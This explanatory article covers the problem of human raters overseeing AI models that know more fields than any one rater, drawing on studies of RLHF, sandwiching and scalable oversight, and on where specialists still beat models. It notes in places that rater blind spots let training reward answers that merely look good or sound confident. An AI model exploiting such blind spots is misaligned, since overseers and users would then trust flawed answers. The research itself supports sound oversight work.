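# Overseeing AI systems that are broader but shallower than their human evaluators

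## What does it mean for a model to be broader but shallower than its evaluators?

An AI model is broader but shallower than its human evaluators when it outperforms each of them in most fields of knowledge, but in each field at least one of them outperforms it. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, tend to fit this description because they learn from text on nearly every subject, while each person who checks their answers has studied only a few in depth. A cardiologist can spot a dangerous dose of a heart drug but may not know whether the model's next answer, about the tax treatment of depreciation on a rental flat, is correct.

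Developers use such judgements to evaluate a model, which means measuring how good its answers are, and to train it. A rater is a person who judges outputs for either purpose. A specialist is a rater with professional-level knowledge of the field an answer belongs to, and an out-of-field rater is one judging an answer outside their own field, however expert they are elsewhere. These labels depend on both the person and the answer, so a cardiologist who is a specialist when judging an answer about heart disease is an out-of-field rater when judging one about tax law.

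### How ratings train a model

Raters mostly either score a single answer, say 6 out of 7, or compare two answers to the same question and record which is better. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for making AI systems behave as people intend, points out that people struggle to assign consistent scores but can compare quickly, even where a precise evaluation is hard. But comparisons lose information. In the survey's example, option A is always worth 1, while option B is worth 10 four times in ten and nothing otherwise. B is worth 4 on average, yet A wins six comparisons out of ten.

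To evaluate a model, the developer mostly just counts how often raters marked its answers correct, or how often they preferred them to another model's.

Training needs a further step, because a model in training produces far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second model that learns from human ratings to predict which outputs raters prefer. A common recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every answer a number r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

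P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal numbers give a 50% chance, and the chance rises towards 100% as A's number increases relative to the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If four raters in five prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the numbers is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4, whether or not those four were right.

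The reward model then stands in for the raters. The main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) stress in *Human-AI Complementarity* that it depends on people judging outputs accurately. When people can't, training risks rewarding answers that only look good.

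Whether people can judge accurately depends a good deal on the subject. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) lists simple image labelling and sorting text by sentiment among the tasks that a general crowd handles well. It gives an analysis of a geopolitical crisis and a piece of health advice as examples of work that raters without the relevant background cannot reliably judge.

### Breadth, depth and who beats whom

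Depth is how well a person or model performs on the hard questions within one field, and breadth is the number of fields in which they perform competently. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems on much the same two axes. It measures depth against adults who have the relevant skill, with its "Expert" level beginning at the 90th percentile, and breadth as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen threshold. Almost any chatbot is broad if that threshold is low, but the same chatbot may have no breadth at all if the threshold is the level of a good specialist.

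Whether a model is broader but shallower than its evaluators also depends on whether it is compared with one person or with a group. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general intelligence by comparison with a single well-educated adult and expressly excludes the combined knowledge of all such adults. A model could match one adult long before it matches all of them combined, and in between it can be broader than any single rater but shallower than the raters as a group. Its depth can also vary across abilities. On the paper's ten-part test, GPT-5, a 2025 model, got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories, a profile the paper calls "jagged".

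Suppose three raters and a model take the same hard exams in three fields. The scores below are invented and give the percentage of questions each gets right.

| | Cardiology | Tax law | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 92 | 25 | 50 | 56 |
| Tax lawyer | 30 | 90 | 25 | 48 |
| Chemist | 45 | 20 | 93 | 53 |
| Model | 75 | 70 | 78 | 74 |
| Best rater in each field | 92 | 90 | 93 | 92 |

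With a pass mark of 65, the model has a breadth of three and each person has a breadth of one. The model's average score is well above every person's, but in each column someone beats the model by at least 15 points.

A model is broader but shallower than its evaluators when each rater scores lower than the model in most fields, but every field has at least one rater who scores higher than the model. That rater can differ from field to field, and no single rater can beat the model in all of them. Because each rater leads the model in fewer than half the fields, covering every field takes at least three raters. If specialists each lead in a single field and the model answers questions in a hundred, the developer needs a hundred specialists.

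Together, the three raters can judge answers in every field, though none of them can do so alone. The quality of the ratings therefore depends on how the developer uses the pool. If answers come evenly from the three fields and go to whichever rater is free, the raters' average exam score in the field they are judging is 52, well below the model's 74. Two in three ratings then come from someone who knows less about the subject than the model does. If each answer goes to the matching specialist instead, the average rises to 92 with the same three raters. Having all three rate every answer and taking a majority vote would not obviously fix the problem, because the specialist would be outnumbered two to one.

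Matching an answer to a qualified evaluator gets harder when the answer crosses fields. A heart patient might ask whether a new drug is safe, how it reacts with a supplement, and whether its cost is tax-deductible. Different experts could judge each part, but none could judge the whole answer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) start from this problem in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*. They argue that people specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder, so no single person can verify a solution that spans disciplines. Their remedy uses complementary labels, which are judgements that one particular option is wrong. People already have the knowledge needed to check such answers, but the developer has to find the right person for each answer, divide up answers that need several people, and combine their verdicts.

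The table simplifies in at least two ways. First, exam scores measure the ability to answer questions, but a rater needs the ability to judge answers, and people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Second, the fields are fairly arbitrary units. A cardiologist who scores 92 overall may do much worse on congenital heart defects, perhaps worse than the model. If the fields were divided finely enough, some columns might have no rater ahead of the model, even though every column in the current table has one.

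### Two other cases

If the model's row were 10, 10 and 10, every rater would know more than the model in every field. It would still be better to have the tax lawyer rate the tax answers, but a mismatch would matter less, and the main worries would be carelessness and fatigue. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) describes something close to this. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on human ratings to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries became better than the posters' own, so in one sense the model was already ahead of people, but the raters could still tell a good summary from a bad one. The researchers improved the ratings through quality control, clearer questions, worker training and better aggregation, without having to find raters with rare knowledge.

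At the other extreme, the row reads 96, 96 and 96, and the model outperforms every specialist. Cotra's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go and probably makes moves that even top players could not reliably recognise as good. This is not a problem for training in Go, because the rules determine who won and the program can learn from wins and losses without any human opinion. No such rules determine whether health advice is good. If a model gave better health advice than every doctor, the developer could no longer have its answers checked by someone more knowledgeable. A doctor might still catch a particular mistake, but the developer could not count on the doctors to have the knowledge the model lacked.

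One model can fall under different cases in different fields. If the chemistry score in the table rose to 95 and the other scores didn't change, chemistry would move to the last case, but in cardiology and tax law the problem would still be reaching the right person.

### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Most research on supervising strong models is called scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on using limited human oversight effectively. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) were concerned with "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills" that a task needs. Google DeepMind now uses the term "amplified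 oversight" because, as Jain and colleagues explain, "scalable" can also suggest covering a large number of inputs.

Neither definition fits a broad but shallow model well. The model outperforms "us" if "us" means each rater alone, but not if it means all the raters together. The limited resource is specifically the time of the one person in the pool who knows the field, rather than human attention in general.

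The best-known way to test scalable oversight is sandwiching, which Cotra proposed. Researchers pick a task on which a model falls between two groups of people, one less capable than it and one more capable. They then look for a procedure that lets the less capable group reproduce the judgements of the more capable one. Cotra gives three examples:

- people who cannot code try to get a model to write short functions as well as it does after training by expert engineers;
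- people who know very little economics or physics try to match the results of training by experts in those subjects;
- people who speak English or French, and barely know the other language, try to match the results of training by bilinguals.

She guessed that success would take some mix of using models to help people judge, breaking problems into pieces for many people to work on, explaining things in simpler terms, and training the raters better.

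Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a cycle. The non-specialists work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well, without any help from specialists, including existing written material. The specialists then check whether that confidence was justified. If it was not, the researchers change the method and repeat the cycle. They aim to eventually develop a method that works on the first attempt, without anyone checking the result.

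Their own experiment in 2022 was a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of live specialists. Participants answered multiple-choice questions by chatting with an AI assistant they knew was unreliable. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. The other, QuALITY, tested comprehension of a story of about 5,000 words under a five-minute limit. On MMLU, people alone averaged 57%, the best model-only set-up reached 66%, and people with the assistant averaged 75%. On QuALITY, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. Published estimates for expert humans were 90% on MMLU and 93.5% on QuALITY.

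These results were encouraging, but the study was small, with four participants counted on each task. The researchers noted that participants saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers would not, and that they sometimes accepted confident false claims from the assistant. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) later reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias*. On MMLU, participants who ended up with the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the assistant than those who ended up wrong (4.5 on average against 5.6), and a replication showed a wider gap. That would fit a simple strategy of answering what one knows and deferring to the model on the rest. If so, part of the gain came from scattered knowledge that the people had and the model lacked, and little of it from skill at cross-examining a model. The pattern did not appear on QuALITY. In Recchia and colleagues'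 own two studies, which used questions chosen to be hard for people without specialised knowledge, the methods they tested brought no overall advantage.

Two details of the 2022 experiment are relevant to a pool of raters with uneven knowledge. First, the four MMLU participants scored 66% without AI help when the researchers combined their answers in a vote weighted by confidence, nine points above their individual average and level with the best model-only result. Second, the study began with five people per task and dropped one from each. The person dropped from the MMLU group had scored 84% unaided, far above the model. Bowman and colleagues had good reason to exclude that person, since sandwiching requires participants who lack what the model knows, but a developer trying to get accurate ratings would have wanted to give them more work.

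Sandwiching deliberately excludes specialists from training. In the discussion under her post, Cotra endorsed a reader's demand that they be "completely and totally absent from the training process", including the data. The restriction makes sense because researchers are simulating a situation in which no specialist can check the model, to learn how people will cope. Another reader pointed out that GPT-3, the current model at the time, might fit a different description, knowing more than the average person about a very broad range of things but not more than the best person in any of them.

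When a model is broader but shallower than its evaluators, specialists who can judge its answers are available, but their time is expensive. In a sandwiching experiment on heart questions, raters from outside the field judge the model's answers, and a cardiologist marks the results only at the end. A developer who needs good ratings has to send the heart questions to the cardiologist from the start and the tax questions to someone else. Sandwiching could still help, because a method that let an out-of-field rater approach a specialist's accuracy would reduce how much specialist time is needed. But *Comprehension Audits* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

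## Where do specialists still know more than the models?

Specialists can correct a model only where they have knowledge that the model lacks. By late 2026, they no longer have this advantage in every field. Published results make it hard to tell where they still do, because many compare a model with laypeople or generalists. A model that is broader but shallower than its evaluators would outscore the people in most such comparisons. With the invented exam scores in the earlier table, a researcher who compared the model's cardiology score only with the tax lawyer's would conclude that AI had overtaken people in cardiology.

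### Mathematics

In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, meaning that multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that decades of human work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and that many researchers expected the answer to be 2. On this famous open problem, the model got further than all the specialists who had ever tried to solve it, many of whom were leaning towards the wrong answer.

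Losing the specialists' lead matters less in mathematics than it would elsewhere, because a proof checker can take over much of their work. A proof checker is a program that verifies that every step of a proof written in a formal language, such as Lean, follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so nobody has to read a proof that passes. OpenAI's result on the matrix exponent has a Lean formalisation.

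Proof checkers can also be stricter than human readers. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote the computer-checked version in 24 days. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

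Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole-number exponent n above 2. Suppose a model formalises the claim that no such a, b and c satisfy the equation for every such exponent at once. The two claims look alike, but the second is far weaker, and a good student could prove it in a few lines. A proof checker would accept that proof, and anyone who saw only the result would think the model had proved Fermat's theorem.

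A theorem's statement is usually much quicker to read than its proof, but reading it can still require a specialist. The classification theorem sorts the finite simple groups into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, and a mistake in any one definition would change what the theorem means. A proof checker also doesn't help with an answer in ordinary prose. If a student asks why a proof works, someone has to judge whether the explanation is right and whether a student could follow it.

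### Choosing AI experiments

Specialists have also lost ground in at least part of AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared models with 24 researchers who had experience directly related to the tasks, some of them recently at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the University of Oxford. They paid each researcher to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field first. At least two people attempted each of the eight tasks, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. Only the best human attempt counted, so a model had to beat the best specialist on each task, which is much harder than beating an average one.

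The tasks included choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model under test described experiments in words, read the results after a fixed coding agent ran them on a single chip, and decided what to try next. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much of that time people and models needed to reach the same score, so a model that needed 20 hours when the best expert needed 40 would get a rating of 2.

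Claude Opus 5.5 rated 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, rated 0.03. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while one by a human expert cost $9,123, including salary.

The choice of tasks somewhat favored the models, because each task had a clear score that a program could compute, typically within ten minutes, and real research seldom offers that. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the rating of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to make the drop statistically significant, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because the human experts it was measured against had the scoring method.

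Even on these tasks, the experts were better at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The difference in originality was less clear. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no component that was new to the literature in any of them, or in any of the human submissions.

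*TasteVal* gave everyone the problem to work on, so it does not test whether models can choose one. The evidence still suggests that people are better at choosing. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, from August 2026, consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, with a record of which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time.

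*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write research proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared the proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

However, both benchmarks score models on how closely their choices resemble human ones, so a model with better judgement than the field would lose marks for it. *TasteVal* scored experiments by how well they worked, which makes its result in the models' favour harder to dismiss than these two results against them.

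There is also some evidence that models can criticise finished work better than specialists. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), GPT-5.5 preferred Claude's feedback on draft papers to reports by paid experts. Former journal editors also favoured the AI feedback, which matters because one model's approval of another would be weak evidence alone. The result is more directly relevant to raters than an exam score would be, since much of a rater's work is criticising answers. However, the study compared feedback for revising drafts and did not test decisions about what to publish.

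### Medicine

In medicine, models have a large lead over generalists, but how they compare with specialists is much less clear. Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist physicians using textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

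The test was closer to real practice than a multiple-choice exam. In *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues give the system or physician a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. The system or physician then asks questions and orders tests one step at a time. A program with access to the full case answers each request, and makes up a realistic result if the case record doesn't contain one. A second program compares the final diagnosis with the true one.

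But the journal's cases come from all over medicine, so the test measures breadth as well as depth. A generalist would probably refer one of these patients to a specialist, but the physicians in the study could not. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft tested individual physicians and did not include specialist teams. A model that lost to the relevant specialist on every case could still have beaten each generalist by a wide margin. Microsoft's figures don't show whether its model would lose to those specialists or beat them.

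An earlier study also did not compare the AI with specialists. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's system AMIE with 20 primary care physicians in text consultations with actors playing patients. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy, but they held no consultations of their own.

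A direct comparison requires specialists to answer questions from their own field, as they did in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* (Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues, 2025). Doctors in European hospitals wrote down questions that came up in their work in radiation oncology. Three senior specialists and a model each answered 50 of them, and doctors rated the answers without knowing who had written which.

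On a scale from 1 to 5, the model averaged 3.38 and the specialists 3.63, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors marked 16% of the model's answers and 13% of the specialists' answers as potentially harmful.

The averages obscure some differences that matter for a rater pool. One of the three specialists did significantly better than the model. The model's answer was worse than all three specialists' answers on nine questions and better than all three on two. The model also scored higher than the average specialist on the brain and nervous system (4.20 against 3.60) but lower on prostate cancer (2.82 against 3.37). Each topic had only a few questions, so these topic scores are rough, but they illustrate how a model can be ahead of specialists on one topic in their field and behind on another.

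Dennstädt and colleagues used an open model that ran on a single desktop computer and collected their questions in 2024. The leading models of 2026 are far stronger and would probably do better, but we can't tell from that whether they would beat the best of the three specialists. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital comparing MAI-DxO's assessments of real patients with physicians' assessments. The study will help settle the matter only if those physicians include specialists in the conditions the patients turn out to have.

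Developers should be wary of assuming that any doctor is qualified to judge every medical answer. Many doctors now seem to have less relevant knowledge than the model on hard diagnoses outside their specialty.

### Code and professional work

Specialists keep a clearer lead when someone has to use the answer for a particular project or client. In software, a project's maintainer decides which changes to accept, or "merge", and may reject a change that works because it duplicates something elsewhere in the project or will be hard to build on later. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 49.1%, in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

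About half of the best model's changes fell short of a maintainer's standard, so a maintainer who reviews them still has much to correct. A human programmer might not do better, since maintainers also reject plenty of human work.

Tax work offers a more detailed example. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) includes a benchmark of 50 tax assignments, which tax experts wrote and reviewed. Surge sells training data and the services of expert raters to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models still need experts. But Surge's example of a missed deadline is easy to check by hand.

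A client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to sell it. She asks whether it would be better for taxes to close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. Under the usual US rules, a seller can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Assume that Anna had lived there for years before moving out:

- For a sale in October 2026, the five years begin in October 2021, and she lived there for about 34 months of them.
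- For a sale in January 2027, they begin in January 2022, and the figure is about 31 months.
- For a sale at the end of August 2027, they begin at the end of August 2022, and the figure is 24 months, just enough.

An AI agent correctly told Anna that either of her dates would meet the residence requirement, but it did not mention that she could lose the exclusion if the sale slipped past August 2027. At a tax rate of 15%, for example, losing all of it would cost her $37,500.

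Everything the agent said on this point was true, so a rater who checked the answer sentence by sentence would have found no mistake. Only a rater who knew that the rule implies a deadline and that sales often run late could have marked it down for the omission. Raters miss omissions like this when they work outside their own field.

The model Astra left out the deadline in all five of its attempts, while Opus 5.5 included it in all five of its own. But Opus was no safer in general. In another assignment, it told a separating couple, without checking, that they were not legally married, and based its retirement advice on that claim.

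Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best pass rate on the whole tax benchmark, at 10.8%. Surge AI counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets at least 95% of the experts' criteria, so an answer that met 90% of them would fail. The low pass rate means that a tax expert would usually have had something to add or correct, though a failed answer could still be useful.

### Mistakes on easy questions

A model can outperform specialists on hard questions and still make mistakes that almost anyone could catch. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) presents 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that at least one model had got wrong. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of each question. Misreading images accounted for 73% of the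 wrong answers.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately started from known failures, so 14% is not the rate at which models fail on ordinary easy questions. But it suggests that a good average, or one good answer, is a poor guide to how a model will do on the next attempt. If a model beats cardiologists on average but sometimes misreads a chart, someone still has to check the chart, though the checker may not need to be a cardiologist.

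### Which tasks still fit the description?

Models have most clearly overtaken specialists on tasks where a program can mark the result. For example, a program can check a proof or score an AI experiment in minutes. As with AlphaGo Zero, developers can train models on these tasks without human ratings, which is probably one reason the models have got ahead.

The description of models as broader but shallower than specialists still fits best where a good answer depends on things the question doesn't mention, such as a deadline the client has never heard of or the plans of a software project. It probably also fits choosing what to research, though the evidence is weaker. In medicine, models may already be better than specialists at hard diagnosis, but it is unclear which of them knows more about the finer points of a specialty.

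In both tax and code, the specialists' own standards define success, so a model can match those standards but cannot show that it has exceeded them. If a model gave better tax advice than the experts who wrote the criteria, Surge's benchmark could count the improvement as a mistake. The specialists' lead is therefore hardest to verify in the fields where developers most depend on it.

A single field can include some work that needs a specialist and some that doesn't. In Anna's case, a program could calculate the gain on her condo, and any careful reader with the two-year rule in front of them could confirm that both of her dates were fine. But finding the August 2027 deadline required someone who knew to look for it.

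## What do raters miss when they judge answers outside their field?

Half an hour of web searching does little to help people answer hard questions outside their field. The standard evidence is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions and tried to make them impossible to answer with a search engine. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. People who had a PhD in the field, or were working towards one, got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that they later identified as flawed.

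Each question had four options, so guessing alone would average 25%. Someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest would average k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 34% therefore corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, and a score of 65% to knowing 53%. With half an hour of searching, the outsiders did about as well as someone who knew one answer in eight and guessed the rest.

On questions this hard, the outsiders mostly couldn't pick the right answer from four options, even though recognising an answer is often easier than writing one. Their 34% accuracy doesn't show how well outsiders would do on ordinary questions, because the question writers were aiming for questions that outsiders would get wrong.

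GPQA also leaves out part of a rater's job, which is working out which sentences to doubt. A chatbot's answer often runs to several paragraphs, most of them correct.

### Errors that anyone could have checked

Raters miss some errors that take no expertise to spot. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) chose 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and left out maths, coding and other subjects that might need special knowledge. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each question, varying in length, language mistakes and factual errors, and corrected them by hand where necessary. One answer with major errors advised stressed people to drink ten cups of coffee a day and take up "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

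On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 US workers with long records of accepted work compared the answers in pairs. Another 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, compared a smaller sample. They had to hold a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, so "graduates" describes them better.

Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A higher rating means that raters chose that version more often:

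| Version of the answer | Crowd | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical mistakes but no factual errors, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

Elo ratings work like the Bradley–Terry numbers in a reward model, but on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If a tie counts as half a win, the crowd would choose the long answer with major errors over the short correct one 58% of the time, compared with 31% for the graduates. If both answers were long, the crowd would choose the correct one over the one with major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the graduates.

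Wu and Aji also asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language, but this did not significantly improve the crowd's ratings. Since the questions were easy, the most likely explanation is that many crowd workers did not check the facts, or gave them little weight. The experiment did not measure what they would have missed if they had checked.

People can miss errors even when they have all the information they need to find them. In the DeFacto dataset, annotators compared summaries with their source texts. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a recheck of this dataset in which an AI model suggested possible errors and human annotators decided which were real. Of 500 summaries that DeFacto listed as consistent with their source, 128 contained errors. Finding them required careful reading but no knowledge beyond the source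 text. So when raters miss an error outside their field, lack of expertise may not be the reason, and a specialist might have missed it too.

### Confident wording

Raters also see fewer errors in text that sounds confident. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative in some cases, and cautious and unfamiliar with the topic in others. One group of crowd workers marked factual and other errors, and another scored overall quality. The researchers also annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves and treated those annotations as correct.

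The crowd found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. In the cautious answers, the crowd reported more factual errors than in answers written without any instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. (These comparisons leave out answers in which the model refused to respond.)

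Inattention does not explain this well. In an earlier part of the study, some of the answers belonged to a different question, and workers rated these lower than the answer beside them more than 97% of the time. But they also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. They seem to have let their overall impression of each answer influence their other judgements of it.

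The reference answers are the weak point because the researchers annotated them knowing what they were testing for, and they acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. The assertive answers also scored higher for overall quality, so training on these scores could make a model sound more confident without making it more accurate.

### Medical answers and emotional support

Medical advice is a better test of missing expertise, because most laypeople cannot check it from general knowledge. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on a health website. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the answers. Laypeople then read a mixture of doctors' answers, AI answers that the physicians considered accurate, and AI answers that they considered inaccurate. In the main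 experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them.

The participants called 87% of the inaccurate AI answers valid, compared with 95% of the accurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. Length doesn't explain this, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. The participants did find the AI answers easier to understand than the doctors'.

However, some of the "inaccurate" answers that laypeople accepted may have been acceptable. Each physician answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked if an answer was accurate, and three maybes and a yes were enough to class it as "inaccurate". The original physicians also knew they were judging AI answers. Six other physicians who did not know the source rated the AI's answers and the doctors' answers about equally accurate, whereas three of the original four rated the AI's much lower.

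For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers first checked the answers section by section. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source to guide them. GPT-5 also looked for errors. Medical experts and fact-checkers then reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of which had caused disagreement among the first readers or between them and GPT-5.

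The first readers had marked as wrong only about one in six of the sections that the medical experts judged to contain an error. The share was about the same for sections that the fact-checkers judged to contain an error.

That is not a general catch rate, because nearly half of the 834 sections were under review after GPT-5 alone had flagged them, so the first readers had by definition missed any errors in them. The medical experts also saw the comments alleging an error before deciding, which may have made them too ready to agree. When two of them reviewed the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time. The figures also pool the medical professionals with the students and AI researchers, so they don't measure how much medical training helped.

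Laypeople can overlook a feature of an answer even when researchers tell them what to look for. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model replied with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a therapist. The researchers focused mainly on endorsement, which mostly means agreeing with the writer's view of why something happened or who was to blame. If someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner out of contempt, "she obviously doesn't respect you" endorses that interpretation, while "that must have hurt" comforts the writer without endorsing it.

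Two clinically trained raters and 94 lay US adults filled in similar checklists. By majority vote, the laypeople caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%) and 86% of the instances of comforting. They also rated the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4), although the friend's replies contained more endorsement.

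Endorsement isn't always a mistake, since the friend who cancelled dinner may really have been rude. The trained raters also agreed only modestly with each other about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Chi and colleagues therefore showed that laypeople overlook something trained raters can see, but they didn't show that the laypeople approved bad advice 40% of the time.

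### Does agreeing on the better answer mean seeing the same errors?

Two medical studies complicate the idea that expertise determines what a rater finds. The first, *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), collected 70 real questions about drug treatment that doctors and a few medical students had sent to a German hospital's advice service. Three doctors, whom the paper calls the beginner, the advanced and the expert, compared the service's answers with those of ChatGPT 3.5.

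| | Beginner (1 year's experience) | Advanced (4 years) | Expert (23 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found false information in ChatGPT's answer | 45.7% | 32.9% | 55.7% |
| Found false information in the physicians' answer | 5.7% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Preferred the physicians' answer | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |

The expert found the most errors, but the beginner found more in ChatGPT's answers than the advanced evaluator did. With only one person at each level, the differences could easily be due to how strict each person was.

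The percentages also don't show whether the evaluators found the same errors. The beginner flagged 32 of ChatGPT's 70 answers and the expert flagged 39, so the two sets could have had as few as one answer in common. The three evaluators agreed almost perfectly about which answer was better, but much less about which answers contained false information. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how consistently different raters judge the same items, was 0.94 for the choice of the better answer and 0.49 for false information, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

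The evaluators weren't supposed to know which answer came from ChatGPT, but they guessed correctly almost every time, which may have made them look harder for its mistakes. Some of those mistakes were also obvious. ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, which a doctor in almost any specialty should notice. A newer model would probably make fewer errors like this, and the remaining ones would be harder to spot.

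The second study found that non-specialists and specialists had nearly the same preferences. In *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, Fujiki, Kodera and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 the Japanese guideline on cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. GPT-4 and cardiologists then answered the same 71 questions from doctors who were not heart specialists. The raters weren't told which answers were the AI's. Ten non-specialist doctors preferred the AI's answers in 81.1% of their comparisons, and three other cardiologists preferred them in 83.6%.

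Two raters who prefer the AI at similar overall rates may still make different choices, so similar rates don't show that the non-specialists judged the answers as well as the cardiologists did. If one rater prefers the AI on 81% of the questions and the other on 84%, they could disagree on up to 35% of them, because the 19% on which the first preferred the human answer might not overlap with the 16% on which the second did. Individual non-specialists preferred the AI on anywhere from 31.0% to 97.2% of the questions, while all three cardiologists were between 83.1% and 84.5%.

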